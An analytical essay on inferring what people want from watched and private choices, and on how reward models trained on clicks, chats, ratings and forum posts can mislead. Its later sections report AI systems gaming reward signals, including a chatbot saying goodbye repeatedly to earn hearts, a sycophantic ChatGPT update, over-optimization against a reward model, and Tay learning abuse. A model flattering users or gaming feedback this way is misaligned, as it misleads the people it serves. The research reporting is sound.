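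He would have enjoyed the clip he skipped, so the skip is a misleading sign of his impulse. But it accurately reflects the preference he endorses, and a feed that responded by showing him fewer such clips would give him what he wanted.

The doubter might instead want to read a former believer's post but skip it because she fears that similar posts will appear when her sister borrows her phone. The feed would record the same skip and learn to hide posts she wants to read. She could avoid this by reading in a private browser window, and some of Cen and colleagues' participants reported doing this or keeping separate accounts for different moods. The log of a person's main account may therefore leave out much of what they do when they feel most private.

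### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay that was supposed to learn from its conversations with people on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic, and it began to post offensive messages. Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours, as Treiman and colleagues recount.

These users knew that a machine was learning from them and changed their behavior to influence it, just as participants in the ultimatum experiments did. Some may have believed what they wrote, while others may have wanted to embarrass Microsoft or amuse one another. We can't tell from their messages alone which users were sincere. Even those who sincerely wanted Tay to be racist had no right to decide how it treated other people.

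Treiman told her university that participants' apparent wish to make AI fair was encouraging, but that "other people might have different agendas." The experiments gave people with such agendas little opportunity to act on them, because the researchers recruited the participants, who could only accept or reject offers. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay, so the people most determined to corrupt it could teach it as much as they liked.

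## What can be inferred from watched and unwatched choices

Unlike Tay's users, who changed their behavior to teach a machine something, some people change theirs so that an observer will learn less about them. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) concluded in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* that an observer can infer nothing about such people without strong assumptions.

### Alice and the three blogs

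In their example, Alice chooses among three political blogs, a, b and c. She knows that a company or government agency is recording what she reads. If she picks a, the observer will conclude that she ranks it above b and c. That may make her uncomfortable enough to read b instead.

Economists usually describe a person as ranking objects, but Cummings and colleagues have Alice rank pairs (x, B), where x is the object she gets and B is the set of comparisons her choice reveals. Reading a gives her the pair (a, {a above b, a above c}), and reading b gives her (b, {b above a, b above c}). She chooses the pair she likes best.

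Two further assumptions seem to restrict Alice's behavior. The first is that, given the same blog, she always prefers to reveal less. The second is that her taste in blogs doesn't depend on what she reveals. If she would rather read a than b when both reveal the same thing, she would still rather read a if both revealed something else. She therefore has a definite ranking of the blogs themselves, which is what the observer wants to know.

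Under their Proposition 2, any choices are compatible with any ranking of the objects. If Alice reads b every day, she may like b best, or she may like a best and want to hide it. She may even like b least and read it because she can't bear anyone to think she favors a or c. The observer can't rule out any of the six possible rankings, even if he controls which blogs she can choose from.

Alice's preference for revealing less doesn't help him, because each of the three blogs reveals exactly two comparisons. Her choice of blog changes only which comparisons she reveals, and the assumptions allow her to dislike revealing some far more than others.

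The result holds if Alice expects the observer to take her choices at face value. Cummings and colleagues prove that it also holds if she expects him to allow for her privacy concerns, or to allow for her expecting this, and so on.

### A model that choices can refute

To get further, Cummings and colleagues propose an additive model. Alice gets a value u(x) from reading blog x, and pays a cost v(x, y) for revealing that she ranks x above each blog y that she passed over. She chooses the blog with the highest score:

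score of x = u(x) − the sum of v(x, y) over every rejected blog y.

Suppose that blogs a, b and c are worth 5, 3 and 1 to her. Revealing that she ranks a above b lowers a's score by 1, and revealing that she ranks a above c, her father's favorite, lowers it by 3. She doesn't mind revealing any other comparison. If she can read only a or b, then a scores 5 − 1 = 4 and b scores 3, so she reads a. If c is also available, a scores 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 and b still scores 3, so she reads b. An observer who ignored privacy would find this inconsistent, because adding c did not make b a better blog.

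Some patterns of choice would refute the model. Suppose Alice chooses a over b, but switches to b when a fourth blog, d, is added. Under the model, she must mind revealing that she ranks a above d more than revealing that she ranks b above d. Suppose adding d also makes her switch from b to c when she is choosing between those two, and from c to a when she is choosing between those. She would then have to mind the comparison of d with a more than with b, with b more than with c, and with c more than with a, which is impossible.

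But even if the model fits, it doesn't show which blog Alice likes best. Suppose a is worth only 1 to her, and the penalty for revealing that she ranks either of the others above a is 4. When she can read only a or b, a scores 1 − 1 = 0 and b scores 3 − 4 = −1, so she reads a. With all three available, a scores −3, b scores −1 and c scores −3, so she reads b. These are the same choices as before, although b is now her favorite. In general, lowering a blog's value, and raising the penalty for revealing that she ranks anything above it by the same amount, lowers every score equally, so Alice's choices don't change.

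The observer needs something from outside the model, such as a comparison that Alice doesn't mind revealing or a choice she makes unseen. *Ashamed to be selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012) uses unseen choices. In its model, a person first chooses in private which set of possible divisions of money she will face, then picks a division from that set in front of the recipient. She feels ashamed if she doesn't pick the one she considers best by her own norm. Dana and colleagues' dictators faced much the same situation when they could pay a dollar to leave the game quietly. The amount a person would pay to avoid having a generous option in front of the recipient measures her shame. Dillenberger and Sadowski can identify her private ranking of the divisions, her norm and her shame from her private choices among sets.

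### What the theorem does not show

Cummings and colleagues assume that Alice has a ranking she would follow if her choices told nobody anything, so in their model her unwatched choices reveal that ranking. They don't investigate whether real people have such a ranking, follow it when they are alone, or endorse it. So even if watched choices reveal nothing, their theorem doesn't show that unwatched choices reveal what people value. Applied to the viewer, the model would treat his late-night clicks as expressing his ranking by definition, and it would leave out his request to see fewer humiliation clips.

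Watched choices can also be useful in practice, despite the theorem. The theorem allows Alice to have any privacy concern, even a very strange one that makes her read her least favorite blog every day to hide her tastes. An observer who knows that Alice's employer hates blog a can reasonably guess which way her choices are biased.

### Three explanations of one change

Suppose a woman often replies to strangers' posts and each time chooses between a kind reply and a cruel one. She picks the kind reply 90% of the time when her friends are watching and 60% of the time when she believes nobody can trace it to her.

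The choice formula for reward models works with log-odds. The odds of a kind reply are 9 to 1 when her friends are watching and 1.5 to 1 when they aren't. The natural logarithms of these are 2.20 and 0.41. To explain the change, the formula needs two more terms:

P(kind) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d + m))).

Here d is how much more she wants to send the kind reply than the cruel one, m is how strongly concern for her image affects her choice, and β is how consistently she chooses what she wants more. At least three explanations fit her choices.

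| Explanation | Friends watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| Image concern | d = 0.41, m = 1.79, β = 1 | d = 0.41, m = 0, β = 1 |
| Less consistent choices | d = 2.20, m = 0, β = 1 | d = 2.20, m = 0, β = 0.18 |
| Changed desire | d = 2.20, m = 0, β = 1 | d = 0.41, m = 0, β = 1 |

If image concern is the explanation, she slightly prefers kindness for its own sake, and is kinder when watched because she cares what her friends think of her. If her choices have become less consistent, she wants to be kind just as much when alone, but she rushes or stops paying attention, and her consistency falls to about 18% of what it was. If her desire has changed, she cares less about the stranger when she is alone, perhaps because she sees no one's face to remind her that the stranger has feelings.

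All three explanations give exactly 90% and 60%, so watching her send another thousand replies wouldn't show which is right. But they have very different implications for an AI system that drafts her replies. If carelessness explains the cruel replies, the system should draft kind ones, because she chooses those when she pays attention. If image concern explains the kind ones, she has only a weak preference for kindness itself.

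Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in competitive games. A careful player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake, because behavior depends only on the ratio of the rewards to the randomness. They can recover the rewards and the randomness separately only by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, adds that if a model leaves out a relevant circumstance, the reward it learns can include that circumstance's effects. For the woman, the missing circumstance would be her friends.

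The viewer picks the humiliation clip 5% of the time with his friends and 73% of the time alone. Carelessness may contribute to that change but can't fully explain it, because less consistent choices move a percentage toward 50% but never past it. For example, carelessness could explain a fall from 90% to 60%, but not to 40%.

### Adding a choice with no social meaning

An observer can tell concern for her image from carelessness by also watching the woman make choices that don't reflect on her character. Suppose she picks tomato soup over lentil soup 80% of the time when her friends are there, which is odds of 4 to 1, or a log-odds of 1.39.

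If only image concern changes when she is alone, she should still pick tomato soup 80% of the time, since nobody thinks better of her for picking it. If her consistency falls to 18%, the log-odds should fall to about 0.26, which means she should pick tomato soup only 56% of the time. A hundred choices in each condition would easily distinguish 80% from 56%.

Both explanations may be partly right. Suppose she picks tomato soup two-thirds of the time when alone. Those are odds of 2 to 1, or a log-odds of 0.69, which is half the 1.39 when she is watched, so her consistency has halved. Her log-odds of 0.41 for a kind reply when alone then reflect a desire of 0.81 at half consistency. When her friends are watching, desire and image concern add up to 2.20, so image concern accounts for 1.39. Her desire to be kind is about twice as strong as we would infer from her private replies alone, but her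 friends still have a large effect.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) applies similar reasoning to robots. People first give feedback on a practice task whose goal the researchers have set, so the researchers can measure how consistent each person is. The researchers then use this measurement to interpret feedback on tasks whose goal they don't know. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) uses a similar method in a theory of people who expect others to scrutinize their decisions. Some of these people's choices depend only on the information they have. An observer can learn that information from those choices, then use the other choices to learn how intense the scrutiny is.

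The method works only if the neutral choice is neutral. Choosing lentil soup, for example, might matter to a woman whose friends are vegetarians. The method also assumes that when she is unwatched, she becomes less careful about every choice to the same degree, but she might choose soup absentmindedly and still think hard before insulting someone. Finally, it can't distinguish concern for her image from a change in what she wants, because neither would affect her choice of soup.

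An experiment could separate those two possibilities by having her friends sit in the room without being able to see or find out what she sends. She should remain kind if their company makes her care more about strangers, but behave as she does alone if she only wants to look kind.

### When each person chooses only once

Observers often see only one choice from each person. Suppose 90 people in 100 would send the kind reply with friends watching, and 60 in 100 would send it alone. If being watched never makes anyone crueler, then 60 people are kind either way, 10 are cruel either way, and 30 are kind only when watched. Of the 70 who choose the same reply either way, 86% are kind.

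Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, apply this reasoning to choices that depend on something that seems irrelevant, such as whether an employer enrolls people in a pension plan by default. They show that an observer can learn the preferences of people who choose consistently, but needs to know how preferences relate to sensitivity to the seemingly irrelevant factor before drawing conclusions about everyone. In this example, between 60% and 90% of people prefer to be kind, depending on what the 30 who switch prefer. It would be risky to assume that they resemble the others, because people with weak preferences may be the easiest to sway. Even consistent choices can mislead if someone has a reason to pretend in both settings, for example because she never fully trusts that she is alone.

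### Separating what people want from how they plan

So far, the observer has known the form of the choice formula and only had to find its numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; published in 2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions.

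They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects them. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. The woman's replies, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the exact opposite, and she is perfectly irrational, so she always does what she wants least.
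- She wants nothing at all, and her replies are habits that serve no goal.

Scientists often deal with this problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By that measure, the three absurd descriptions are among the simplest, because each adds only a few instructions to a program that already describes what the woman does. A realistic description would also have to specify how strongly each bias affects her and when. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that realistic descriptions are always more complex. They do prove that reversing both what a person wants and how she plans barely changes the complexity, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants something or its opposite.

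They illustrate the problem with a poker game in which Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, and call because her cards will probably beat his. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and call because he has been playing so confidently that she thinks his hand must be even better. She could make the same call whether she wanted to win or lose.

In practice, we could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but this would help only because we assume she usually acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior and which goals people are likely to have, and nobody can derive them from behavior alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about what someone else wants.

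Economists who model choices over time have known since the 1990s that many different reward functions can produce the same behavior, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Sometimes they can assume the goal and infer something else. For example, if they assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, they can use her choices to infer what she believes about her chances.

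Armstrong and Mindermann's result still allows some explanations to be more plausible than others. Nobody seriously thinks, for example, that the woman wants the opposite of everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with enough data, a few weak assumptions will let them infer the rest. But somebody has to choose those assumptions, and reasonable people may disagree about the ones that matter here.

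### Whether image concern counts

Suppose the observer has shown that image concern explains the woman's entire change, so that this concern is worth 1.79 when her friends are watching. An engineer still has to decide whether it is part of what she wants. He could treat it as a distortion and subtract it, which leaves a weak preference for kindness. Or he could treat her friends' respect as something she values like anything else, and build a system that helps her keep it. Both descriptions predict the same replies, so he can't choose between them by observing more replies.

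The right decision may depend on what the system does. The doubter really wants to keep her family, and a system that showed them her reading history would hurt her badly. But her public silence does not mean that she wants to read more sermons. Her concern about her audience should therefore affect what the system reveals to others, but not what it suggests to her in private.

The woman's case is harder, because she may be glad that her friends make her kinder. The engineer could ask her later, in private, about particular replies, and her answers would give him evidence of what she endorses. But he would still be assuming that her considered answers deserve more weight than her clicks.

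Some engineers already build assumptions like this into reward models. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers usually treat β as a fixed number, as though every human judgment were equally reliable. They instead have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a particular judgment, and set

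β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The constant θ sets how likely bias must be before a judgment is substantially discounted, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgment with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of about 0.95, while one with an 80% chance gets about 0.05 and has little influence on the reward model.

Horter and colleagues tested this mainly on problems with known answers. In one classic problem, Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues built training data in which the biased answer usually won, and found that their method made the resulting model less likely to prefer biased answers.

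Logic shows which answer to the Linda problem is wrong, but no comparable rule shows whether the woman's kind replies or her cruel ones are the mistake. A developer who asked a language model to mark choices influenced by an audience would be assuming that audiences distort what people want. Asking it to mark choices made on impulse while alone would instead assume that being alone distorts what people want.

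### When more viewing means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, they would probably welcome a refill.

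In their model, a user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a forward-looking side, called system 2. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants. After each clip, there is a probability p that system 1 is hooked, in which case the user watches the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness." Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. There is also a probability q that system 2 is still interested after each clip, so the user wants to watch an average of 1/(1 − q) clips. If each of these is worth v, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, then on average

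clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term in each formula comes from clips the user watches after he has had enough. They add to his viewing time, but he gets no benefit from them and loses W on each.

Suppose that v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when a company changes the viewer's feed.

| Feed | Clips he wants | Clips watched on impulse | Total | Welfare |
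|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.80, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish (q = 0.80, p = 0.50) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more moreish (q = 0.80, p = 0.71) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Two of the changes each raise his viewing from five clips to six, but one makes him better off and the other makes him worse off. The company can't tell which has happened from the length of his sessions. As it makes the feed more moreish, he watches more, up to 7.5 clips, at which point he expects to get nothing out of a visit. If the feed becomes any more moreish, he stops coming.

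This can happen even if the company only wants to make him happy, because it mistakenly treats viewing as a measure of welfare. But moreish clips aren't always bad for people. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. In that case, viewing and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge.

To learn more, the company can ask users how many clips they wanted to watch and compare the answers with how many they watched. It can put a break in the feed and see who leaves, since someone who was staying on impulse then has a chance to reconsider. It can also check whether longer sessions go along with fewer people choosing to visit. This evidence helps only if users' system 2 preferences are the ones that count. Someone who thinks that people are most themselves when they are spontaneous could use the same formulas and reach the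 opposite conclusion.

### The donut shop

Behavior alone sometimes contains evidence of an inner conflict. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that looks for such evidence. Its simulated people walk around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. They value a meal less the longer they have to wait for it, and its value falls steeply over the first few steps. A meal worth U that is d steps away feels worth U/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience.

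Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 and a meal at the Vegetarian Cafe is worth 10. From the starting point, the donut shop is four steps away and the cafe is five. The donut feels worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the cafe 10/6 = 1.67, so the person sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut feels worth 6 and the cafe, now one step away, only 10/2 = 5, so the person goes in and eats a donut.

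Evans and colleagues call someone naive if they don't expect to give in to temptation when they pass the donut shop. A sophisticated person expects to give in, so they take a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues gave their program a record of someone who ate donuts on two trips and took the long way round to the cafe on a third. A standard program would infer that this person prefers donuts, the more frequent choice, and treat the cafe trip as random error. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because someone who simply preferred donuts would have had little reason to take the detour. When they showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe.

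Neither figure is far above one half, and the margin of error for the human judges was seven percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The person was simulated, so the judges' agreement with the program isn't evidence that either was right. The result shows that an observer can reasonably doubt that someone prefers what they do most often, but not that three trips are enough to be sure of their preference.

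In another experiment, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a single trip without telling them anything about the walker's tastes. People more often suggested ordinary preferences or mistaken beliefs than temptation. For example, the walker might not have known about a closer donut shop, or might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

### Which models apply to anonymity

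Cummings and colleagues' model deals directly with being watched, but it applies only while people believe that somebody will draw conclusions from their choices. If the doubter thinks that nobody can see what she reads, the downsides of revealing her preferences no longer affect her decision. They affect it again if she starts to worry that her sister will borrow her phone and see similar posts recommended in the feed. An engineer therefore can't classify a choice as watched or unwatched without knowing what the person believed.

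The calculation for the woman's replies also applies, but it requires watched and unwatched choices from the same person. An anonymous forum can't supply these, because nobody can match a post there to what its writer says under her own name. An observer would have only group totals, and could at best set limits like the 60% and 90% above. A video company can link choices made by the same logged-in user, and such users may feel unobserved even though the company can identify them. But it would still need to know when other people were with them.

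Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't include an audience, so it can explain what people do anonymously only if being alone gives system 1 more control. That is plausible for the viewer late at night, and students' less careful answers on anonymous forms are weak evidence for it. But audiences can also trigger impulses. An employee may laugh at his boss's racist joke before he has thought about it, and then need to be alone to decide what he thinks. It would be a mistake to attribute his public laugh to system 2 and his private judgment to system 1.

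Evans and colleagues' donut shop example doesn't involve an audience either, but their method applies more broadly. They list the ways a person might depart from simple, rational choice, then calculate how well each combination explains what the person did. An engineer could add to the list the person's concern about their image and their belief about who is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection would still apply, because the engineer's list determines which explanations the program can find.

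The kind of evidence Evans and colleagues use may be especially helpful for understanding private behavior. When the viewer uses the feed's controls to ask for fewer humiliation clips, he is trying to avoid temptation, like someone who takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The doubter, in contrast, makes an effort to read, by opening a private window, waiting until her family is asleep and deleting her history afterward. An observer can use these efforts to distinguish two people whose clicks look the same, but only if the observer knows what each effort is for. If the doubter stops visiting a website because she thinks an elder checks the router, she is avoiding it because she is afraid of him, and she may still want to read it as much as ever.

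## Reward models trained on private behavior

Companies rarely know why a user avoided a website or opened a private window, but they train AI systems on the resulting records. The table lists five common kinds of data, starting with those people probably feel most anonymous when producing. The order is rough because a forum poster is unnamed but has an audience, while a chatbot user is usually alone but logged in.

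| Data | Whom people expect to see and judge it | What a reward model would learn to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on anonymous forums | Readers who don't know their name | Whatever the most active members write |
| Conversations with a chatbot | Usually nobody | Answers that keep people talking |
| Clicks and watch time | Usually nobody, unless someone shares the room or the account | Whatever holds people's attention |
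| Thumbs-up and heart ratings | At most, the company | Answers that please people at once |
| Paid annotators' comparisons | An employer who may check their work | Answers that fit the employer's instructions |

### Forum posts

Developers begin building a chatbot by training a language model to predict large amounts of text, a step called pretraining. Some of that text comes from forums where people post without their names. Pretraining doesn't use a reward model, but developers often make the reward model by adapting a pretrained language model, so the pretraining text affects what the reward model can recognize.

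A few hostile members can write most of a forum's posts, and others adapt to its norms. A reward model that favored whatever people post there would therefore be a poor guide to what most people want. Many developers filter out abusive posts before pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering is wise.

The researchers trained versions of a small language model, Olmo-1B, on the same filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. Each version then continued thousands of prompts, and a separate program scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which means finding a pattern in the model's internal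 activity that marks toxic text, then pushing the activity away from that pattern as the model writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity without 4chan posts | Toxicity with 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
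| Training on comparisons between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the other model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, though training on good answers made little difference to either. A second set of prompts gave results in the same direction. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one that had seen 4chan, but weak steering did little damage.

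Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network doesn't have room to store every concept separately, so a concept that rarely appears in the training text overlaps with others, and suppressing it disrupts them too. More examples of toxicity help the model represent it distinctly. With steering, 10% worked best, and toxicity began to rise again above that. The best amount could differ for larger models.

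A model can therefore represent an impulse, meaning that it can recognize and predict it, even if developers don't reward the impulse by training the model to express or satisfy it. The feed can show the viewer fewer humiliation clips, as he asked, only if it has learned from examples to recognize them. It doesn't have to treat his finishing such clips as a reason to show them. But representing an impulse can itself cause harm, since the 4chan model was more toxic until the researchers intervened.

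### Chat logs

People tell chatbots things they hide from other people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using software that classifies and summarizes conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. Some of the most distressed users couldn't tell the people caring for them how bad things were.

A chat log shows what someone asked, but usually not whether they were glad of the answer. Engineers have to infer that from other signs, such as whether the person kept talking. Some of the users whom Sharma and colleagues describe consulted Claude compulsively, in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges, about matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. A reward model that treated long conversations as a sign of good answers would score these answers highly, even though people can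 keep asking compulsively without being glad of the answers.

Meta has trained chatbot characters to be engaging, partly on their conversations with users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. To test a new version, Meta randomly gave it to some users and the old one to others, then compared how many people used each and how much. Most of the released versions increased engagement. One version raised the amount of use among active users by 18.2%.

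Active users engaged 2.9% less with the twelfth version than with the previous one. On prompts from users, the reward model had rated the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on prompts from the company's internal chats it did so only 43.7% of the time. The engineers concluded that they had optimized the chatbot too much for the reward model's scores, and decided to keep later versions' win rates below 65%. So even a company that wants only engagement can lose some of it by relying too much on a reward model. More engagement also wouldn't show that users were better off.

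### Clicks and watch time

A reward model trained on clicks and watch time learns what holds people's attention. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in 2025) measured how this differs from what people say they want. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes.

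The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the recent ones. If anger followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. Its tweets also expressed more hostility toward political opponents. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose what they saw.

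Some participants may have been too embarrassed to say they liked angry tweets. But a feed trained only on engagement would have no data showing that they objected to any of those tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained about as much hostility toward the reader's opponents as the algorithm's feed did. People can endorse wanting to see their opponents insulted, so following endorsed preferences won't always make a feed kinder. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a real feed might do better.

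Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of preference directly in a study of young adults and news. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. They gave reliable sources significantly more coins than unreliable ones, but didn't engage with them significantly more.

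Of the 38 people the researchers appear to have checked, 34 had engaged with a type of unreliable news to which they gave at most one coin. The test was easy to fail, so this result may make the problem look more common than it is. People had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so many posts were bound to get one coin or none, and a single click on one of those could be enough to fail.

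The 20 people who were interviewed each arranged 15 posts into a feed for an invented user. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds had about as broad a mix of political views as a feed ranked by popularity. This is more encouraging than the Twitter result, but they were choosing for somebody else while a researcher listened, and they might not read such a feed themselves in private.

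### Hearts and thumbs

Ratings seem better than clicks because people give them on purpose, but few people give them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions users gave to messages from Meta's chatbot. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The training data treated all the others as negative examples, so a message that someone liked but didn't react to was labeled the same as one they disliked.

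The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot to be helpful and safe, but gave the predicted chance of a heart a different weight in each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when they are ending a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained to earn hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The score from the helpfulness reward model fell 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

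The 28% increase meant about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most candid with a chatbot. But we can infer little from the hearts about the other 99,872 messages. The reward model also penalized some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

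OpenAI had a more public failure with ChatGPT. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

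For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer comes out ahead once user ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though neither signal has changed.

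The people who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision. People may like flattery when nobody is watching, as a defender of private choices could argue, but someone who asks whether a business plan is sound usually also wants to know the answer.

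Sharma and colleagues found evidence of such a conflict in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the ordinary conversations they studied.

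However, conversations got well below the average share of thumbs-up ratings when there were signs that the user had already acted against their values. For example, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me." By contrast, people who had adopted false beliefs during a conversation rated it above average, and most showed no regret, so people seem to give lower ratings for harm only once they notice it.

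The ratings applied to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer people liked. They also don't show whether the same people would have preferred a more careful answer.

### Paid annotators' comparisons

Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, following an employer's instructions. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns what they think they should approve, which may differ from what they would enjoy in private. Han and colleagues consider this a weakness because trained annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. It can also help, since an annotator who doesn't need comforting may notice that an answer is only flattery.

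Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over people's judgments, collected 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to take over people's judgments as answers picked at random. So although users' ratings appeared to favor such answers, the reward model neither favored nor penalized them. The prompts were artificial, and the program that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the true effect could be somewhat different.

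No published experiment seems to test whether annotators' comparisons change when they believe they are anonymous. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related argument that the same annotator may judge differently under different working conditions. Most earlier research focused on differences between annotators, such as their backgrounds and beliefs.

The closest experiment, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024), compared discussions in which scientists reviewing conference papers could see one another's names with discussions in which they couldn't. In a survey, 159 reviewers and senior reviewers weakly preferred hiding names, with an average of 0.35 on a scale from −2 to 2. This preference doesn't show which condition makes reviewers more accurate, and the reviewers were anonymous only to one another.

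Researchers could easily test the effect of anonymity directly by randomly assigning annotators either to work anonymously or to have a supervisor review their comparisons by name. Some comparisons would have a known right answer, to measure care, and others would concern embarrassing subjects, to measure candor. Lelkes and colleagues' surveys of students suggest that anonymity might make annotators more candid but less careful. But annotators judge answers rather than describe themselves, so they may have less to hide.

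### The value behind a choice

Even if a choice is sincere, a model may learn the wrong lesson from it. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who explain treatment options thoroughly. By coincidence, these doctors all practice family medicine. An assistant that understood the patient's reason would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that learned only the surface pattern would recommend family doctors.

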